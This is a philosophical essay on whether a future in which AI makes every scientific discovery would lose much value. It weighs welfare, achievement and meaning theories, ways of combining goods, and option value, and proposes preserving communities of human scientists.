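The classification doesn't depend on whether an AI's discoveries count as humanity's progress or are just the output of a tool like a telescope, because Bostrom asks only what a civilisation is able to do. But the value of the outcome could depend a great deal on whether the AI is a tool or a mind. If it is a mind that enjoys finding things out, the joy of discovery continues, and there may be far more of it than before. Krenn and Champion want to express aims such as curiosity and surprise as objectives that a computer can calculate and that don't depend on being human. But a program could score well on a formula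 for curiosity and feel nothing, in which case only the people who read its results would enjoy them.

Arena Magazine fairly criticizes Bostrom for considering only how humans would fare in a solved world, although other kinds of mind would probably make up most of its population. If discovery is equally valuable in any mind, the fate of human science is a small part of the question, and we should mostly ask what the lives of the other minds are like.

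The line between human and machine could also blur. steve.blog quotes Bostrom as saying that anyone hoping to keep up with machines at useful tasks would probably have to start transforming herself early and continue at close to full speed. Suppose a physicist does this and makes a discovery after replacing nearly all of her mind. Her discovery seems to count if human discovery matters because it continues a human history, but not if it matters because an ordinary mind has struggled against its limits. In the second case, she would have done better not to transform herself.

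### What human discovery is worth

The case that little is lost comes from theories of *welfare*, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill list three main theories. The first counts only conscious experiences, and the second counts getting what one wants. People in a solved world could do very well by either standard without discovering anything. The third theory adds objective goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, but a person can gain knowledge from a good teacher without having to discover it.

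A defender of this view can also point out that only about one person in a thousand works as a researcher today, and that few researchers find anything important. If discovery were essential to a good life, almost nobody would have one. The loss of discovery must also be weighed against the terrible things that a solved world would end. Bostrom says in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution that ending them might be reason enough to want such a world.

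This argument is strong, but accepting that only experiences matter means accepting that Peer's life with his chair legs is excellent, and so is a future full of what Forethought calls "happiness machines", which feel bliss and never learn or choose anything. Anyone who thinks such a future would waste most of what was possible already believes that some goods besides experience matter, but they still have to show that human discovery is one of them.

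Theories of achievement offer a reason to think that losing human discovery would be a loss. In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford holds that a person achieves something by competently bringing it about through a difficult process. On her view, the difficulty is a source of value in itself, so an achievement can be very valuable even if its product has no value. Thomas Hurka, in *Games and the Good* (2006), also values difficulty, but he thinks an equally hard activity is worth more if it also produces a great good.

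Suppose two chemists each spend ten years on equally difficult problems. One finds a new drug. The other finds a drug that an AI discovered long ago and kept from her at her request. On Bradford's theory, their achievements are about equal, so human achievement could survive the end of human discovery almost intact. On Hurka's theory, the first chemist has achieved something better because her work benefits patients. An AI that finds every drug first therefore takes away part of the value of achievement, though not the part that comes from difficulty.

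The philosopher Thaddeus Metz would see a greater loss. According to Hammerton, Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, and Bostrom concedes that people in a solved world could not meet this condition. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists. Hammerton thinks this view is plausible but that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against rival theories. The view is easier to accept for knowledge than for medicine, for example, because someone who deeply understands the theory of evolution has much of what Darwin had, while someone who admires a cure has not cured anybody.

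Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), suggests another reason to value discovery. The machine could give a person any experience she wanted, such as the feeling of writing a great novel, while she floated in a tank. Nozick thinks most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we had done them, and because we want contact with a reality that people did not make up.

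A person who learns a truth from an AI is in contact with reality, so this argument doesn't show that the solved world is bad. She can have even closer contact if she repeats the experiment herself. But Nozick also imagines a *result machine*, which produces in the world whatever result a person would have produced. He finds such machines disturbing because they live our lives for us. An AI scientist is quite like a result machine, except that nobody has to use it for everything. Nozick's argument gives people a good reason to keep doing things themselves, including experiments, but less reason to care whether a machine did the experiment first.

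Robert Adams offers probably the best argument for caring about the loss of human discovery. In a 1989 review of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, he suggests thinking of the human future as a vast project, or network of projects, that people share across generations. It includes the "potentially endless quests for scientific knowledge", the arts, and the hope for a more just society. Adams thinks we owe this project some loyalty. He also cares about how one stage of history grows out of another, not only how well people are doing at each stage. Bostrom makes a similar point in a line quoted by The Independent, writing that we should ask about the best trajectory rather than the best state.

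On this view, a person taught by an AI has all the knowledge she could want, but people have abandoned a project they had shared for thousands of years. Whether machines can carry it on depends on what loyalty to the project requires. Parents who hand a farm to their children have not betrayed it, as they would if they sold it to a stranger and forgot about it. Perhaps people who hand science to their AI systems haven't betrayed it either, especially if they still care how it turns out.

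Even if the handover is a betrayal, it is hard to infer from this how much value the future loses. Adams meant his proposal as an alternative to judging futures by impersonal totals of value. Loyalty gives people who belong to the project a reason to continue it, but this does not imply that a future without the project is only a tenth as good.

### How the goods combine

To call the loss drastic, we need to know how the value of human discovery combines with the value of other good things. Hammerton complains that Bostrom suggests the pleasures of a solved world might make up for a lack of meaning without saying how to weigh one source of value against another.

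Suppose the future contains five equally important goods, such as health, happiness, friendship, freedom and human discovery. A solved world realises the first four completely and human discovery at only a tenth of what it could have been. How much of the possible value remains depends on the formula:

| How the goods combine | Value left with human discovery at a tenth | Value left with no human discovery |
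|---|---|---|
| Average of the five | 82% | 80% |
| Average, with human discovery counting for half | 55% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (fifth root of the product) | 63% | 0% |
| Product of the five | 10% | 0% |

If we average the goods, each contributes independently, so four excellent ones make up for most of the loss. Human discovery would have to account for more than 55% of all value before the future lost even half. If we multiply the goods instead, each limits the rest, so a failure in one ruins the whole. Bostrom must mean something like this when he describes a future full of happy minds that lacks another crucial ingredient. The two people who disagreed about the oracle's world may therefore agree on how important human discovery is relative to the other goods, and disagree only about whether the others can compensate for its loss.

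Moorhouse and MacAskill think that value may well be a product of several factors, so that doing badly on one can greatly reduce the total. They give the example of a person whose life goes well in every way except that she suffers from chronic pain or severe depression. That one problem may leave her life much closer to average than to excellent. A future of happy, free people who are all clones of one another might fall short in the same way, because it lacks diversity.

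In Forethought's toy model, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand is worth at least 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half that value. Forethought concludes that even a peaceful, abundant world that everybody likes could lose most of its possible value through a flaw that nobody notices.

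*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because the product of two negative factors is positive, so a future that is terrible in two ways would count as good. But a solved world is not worse than nothing on any of the views considered here, so the objection matters little in this case.

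A better reason to doubt the product, when human discovery is one of the factors, is the gambles it would require. Forethought measures value by the gambles that a person should accept. If a future is worth 10% of the best one, she should be willing to give it up for an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction. Someone who multiplies the five goods would therefore have to accept that risk to everyone in a healthy, happy and free world to get human scientists back. Someone who averages them should refuse any such gamble with an extinction risk above 18%.

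Hardly anyone would take the first gamble. Greaves notes that analysts extend the idea of existential catastrophe beyond extinction to similarly bad outcomes, and a person who refuses this gamble evidently doesn't think losing human discovery is similarly bad. The product also implies that any society that adds nothing to science is worth nothing. Many past societies added very little, and it would be absurd to call the happiest of them nearly worthless for that reason.

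Moorhouse and MacAskill would warn against trusting such reactions too far. They admit that their own conclusion is counterintuitive, and point out that people in the past lived among terrible wrongs without noticing them. We may well be missing something about discovery. But their argument supports, at most, the claim that some unidentified flaw will probably ruin a comfortable future. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which scientific understanding advances, but don't say who does the science. They then list many ways this utopia could go badly wrong, including the mistreatment of digital minds and mistakes about how large the population should be, but they don't list the end of human discovery.

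Some of the views that make a very good future hard to reach would count against human science. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, a wonderful civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On this view, a solved world could easily lose nearly everything, but the loss would come from leaving galaxies empty or using them badly. Setting resources aside for human research would also be wasteful, unless that research was among the very best uses of matter and energy.

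Losing human discovery would be drastic only if other goods lose much of their value without it, or if it outweighs all of them together. Happiness and freedom could reasonably be said to matter in the first way, because misery or slavery spoils much of what else is in a life. The case for human discovery is weak, since people can plainly have friends, health and beauty without it. It seems more like one good among many, so a future without it would be worse than it could have been but would keep most of its value.

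### What to do if we are unsure

This judgement could be wrong. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom calls a change *subjectively bad* if it might be bad and can't be good, and argues that this is a reason to avoid it. A change with a 40% chance of destroying ten units of value and a 60% chance of making no difference has an expected value of −4.

AI that cures diseases is plainly not such a change. A defender could reply that the cures come from machines starting research, while the possible harm comes from people stopping. But even if machines would find every cure anyway, stopping has its own benefits. When the last human biologist retires, she gains thirty years to spend on something else, and other people gain the money that her laboratory cost. We can't be sure that these benefits are worth less than her research, which by assumption nobody needs. Bostrom's test would condemn the end of human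 science only if stopping saved nothing.

We could instead weigh each view by how likely we think it is. Suppose someone is 80% confident in the average and 20% confident in the product. The expected value of the solved world is then 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 68%. More than half of the expected loss comes from the product, even though they think that view is probably false.

That result depends on the unstated assumption that the gap between extinction and the best possible future is equally large on both views. Forethought considers a similar calculation and calls the choice of scale arbitrary. Someone could just as well assume that the two views agree on the size of the gap between some other pair of outcomes, and the expected loss might then be much larger or smaller. In one example, Forethought compares a safe plan with a riskier one that has a greater chance of the best future,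 and which plan comes out better depends on how the scales are matched. The 68% figure is therefore unreliable.

*Option value* is a stronger reason to keep some human science going. An option has value because a person may later learn something that makes her want to use it. Bostrom argues in the 2013 paper that since we may be deeply confused about what is valuable, we should preserve and if possible improve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. The argument works if people might one day conclude that human discovery matters and would then find it hard to restart, even if nobody can prove that discovery is a crucial ingredient or that AI science does no good. A society with working scientists can give up science whenever it likes, but may not be able to get it back after 3,000 years without them.

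This argument needs only weak assumptions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that keeping a small community of scientists reduces the value of the future by 0.5%, and that there is a 20% chance that a wiser generation will decide that human discovery is as valuable as health or friendship. Even on average, reviving discovery would then be worth 18 percentage points, or 3.6 points after allowing for the 80% chance that nobody will want it. Keeping the scientists is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful revival by more than about 14 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 3.6).

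John Stuart Mill thought that to find out which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who know both. Only someone who has discovered something can compare discovery with being told the answer. If everyone who could make that comparison has died, later generations will have to judge the worth of discovery from old memoirs.

An AI that kept good records and was willing to teach could preserve much of people's option to do science, which would make a community of human scientists less valuable. But it could not preserve people's wish to do science, which is what is most likely to be lost. People who grow up near working scientists at least know that such a life is possible.

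Bostrom mentions in passing zones where people switch utopia off, so that a climber who falls really dies. Astral Codex Ten's review raises the possibility that a solved world might have its own version of the Amish, the American religious communities that refuse much modern technology. A town of scientists could keep making their own discoveries in a milder version of such a zone. They would accept the AI's medicine but not its physics, and visitors could join them for a year or for life. In such an abundant world, the town would take almost nothing from other people, so even if only a few cared about human discovery, the rest would have little reason to refuse them. The hardest question would be what to tell the children, because they could not choose to do without the AI's answers until they knew those answers existed.
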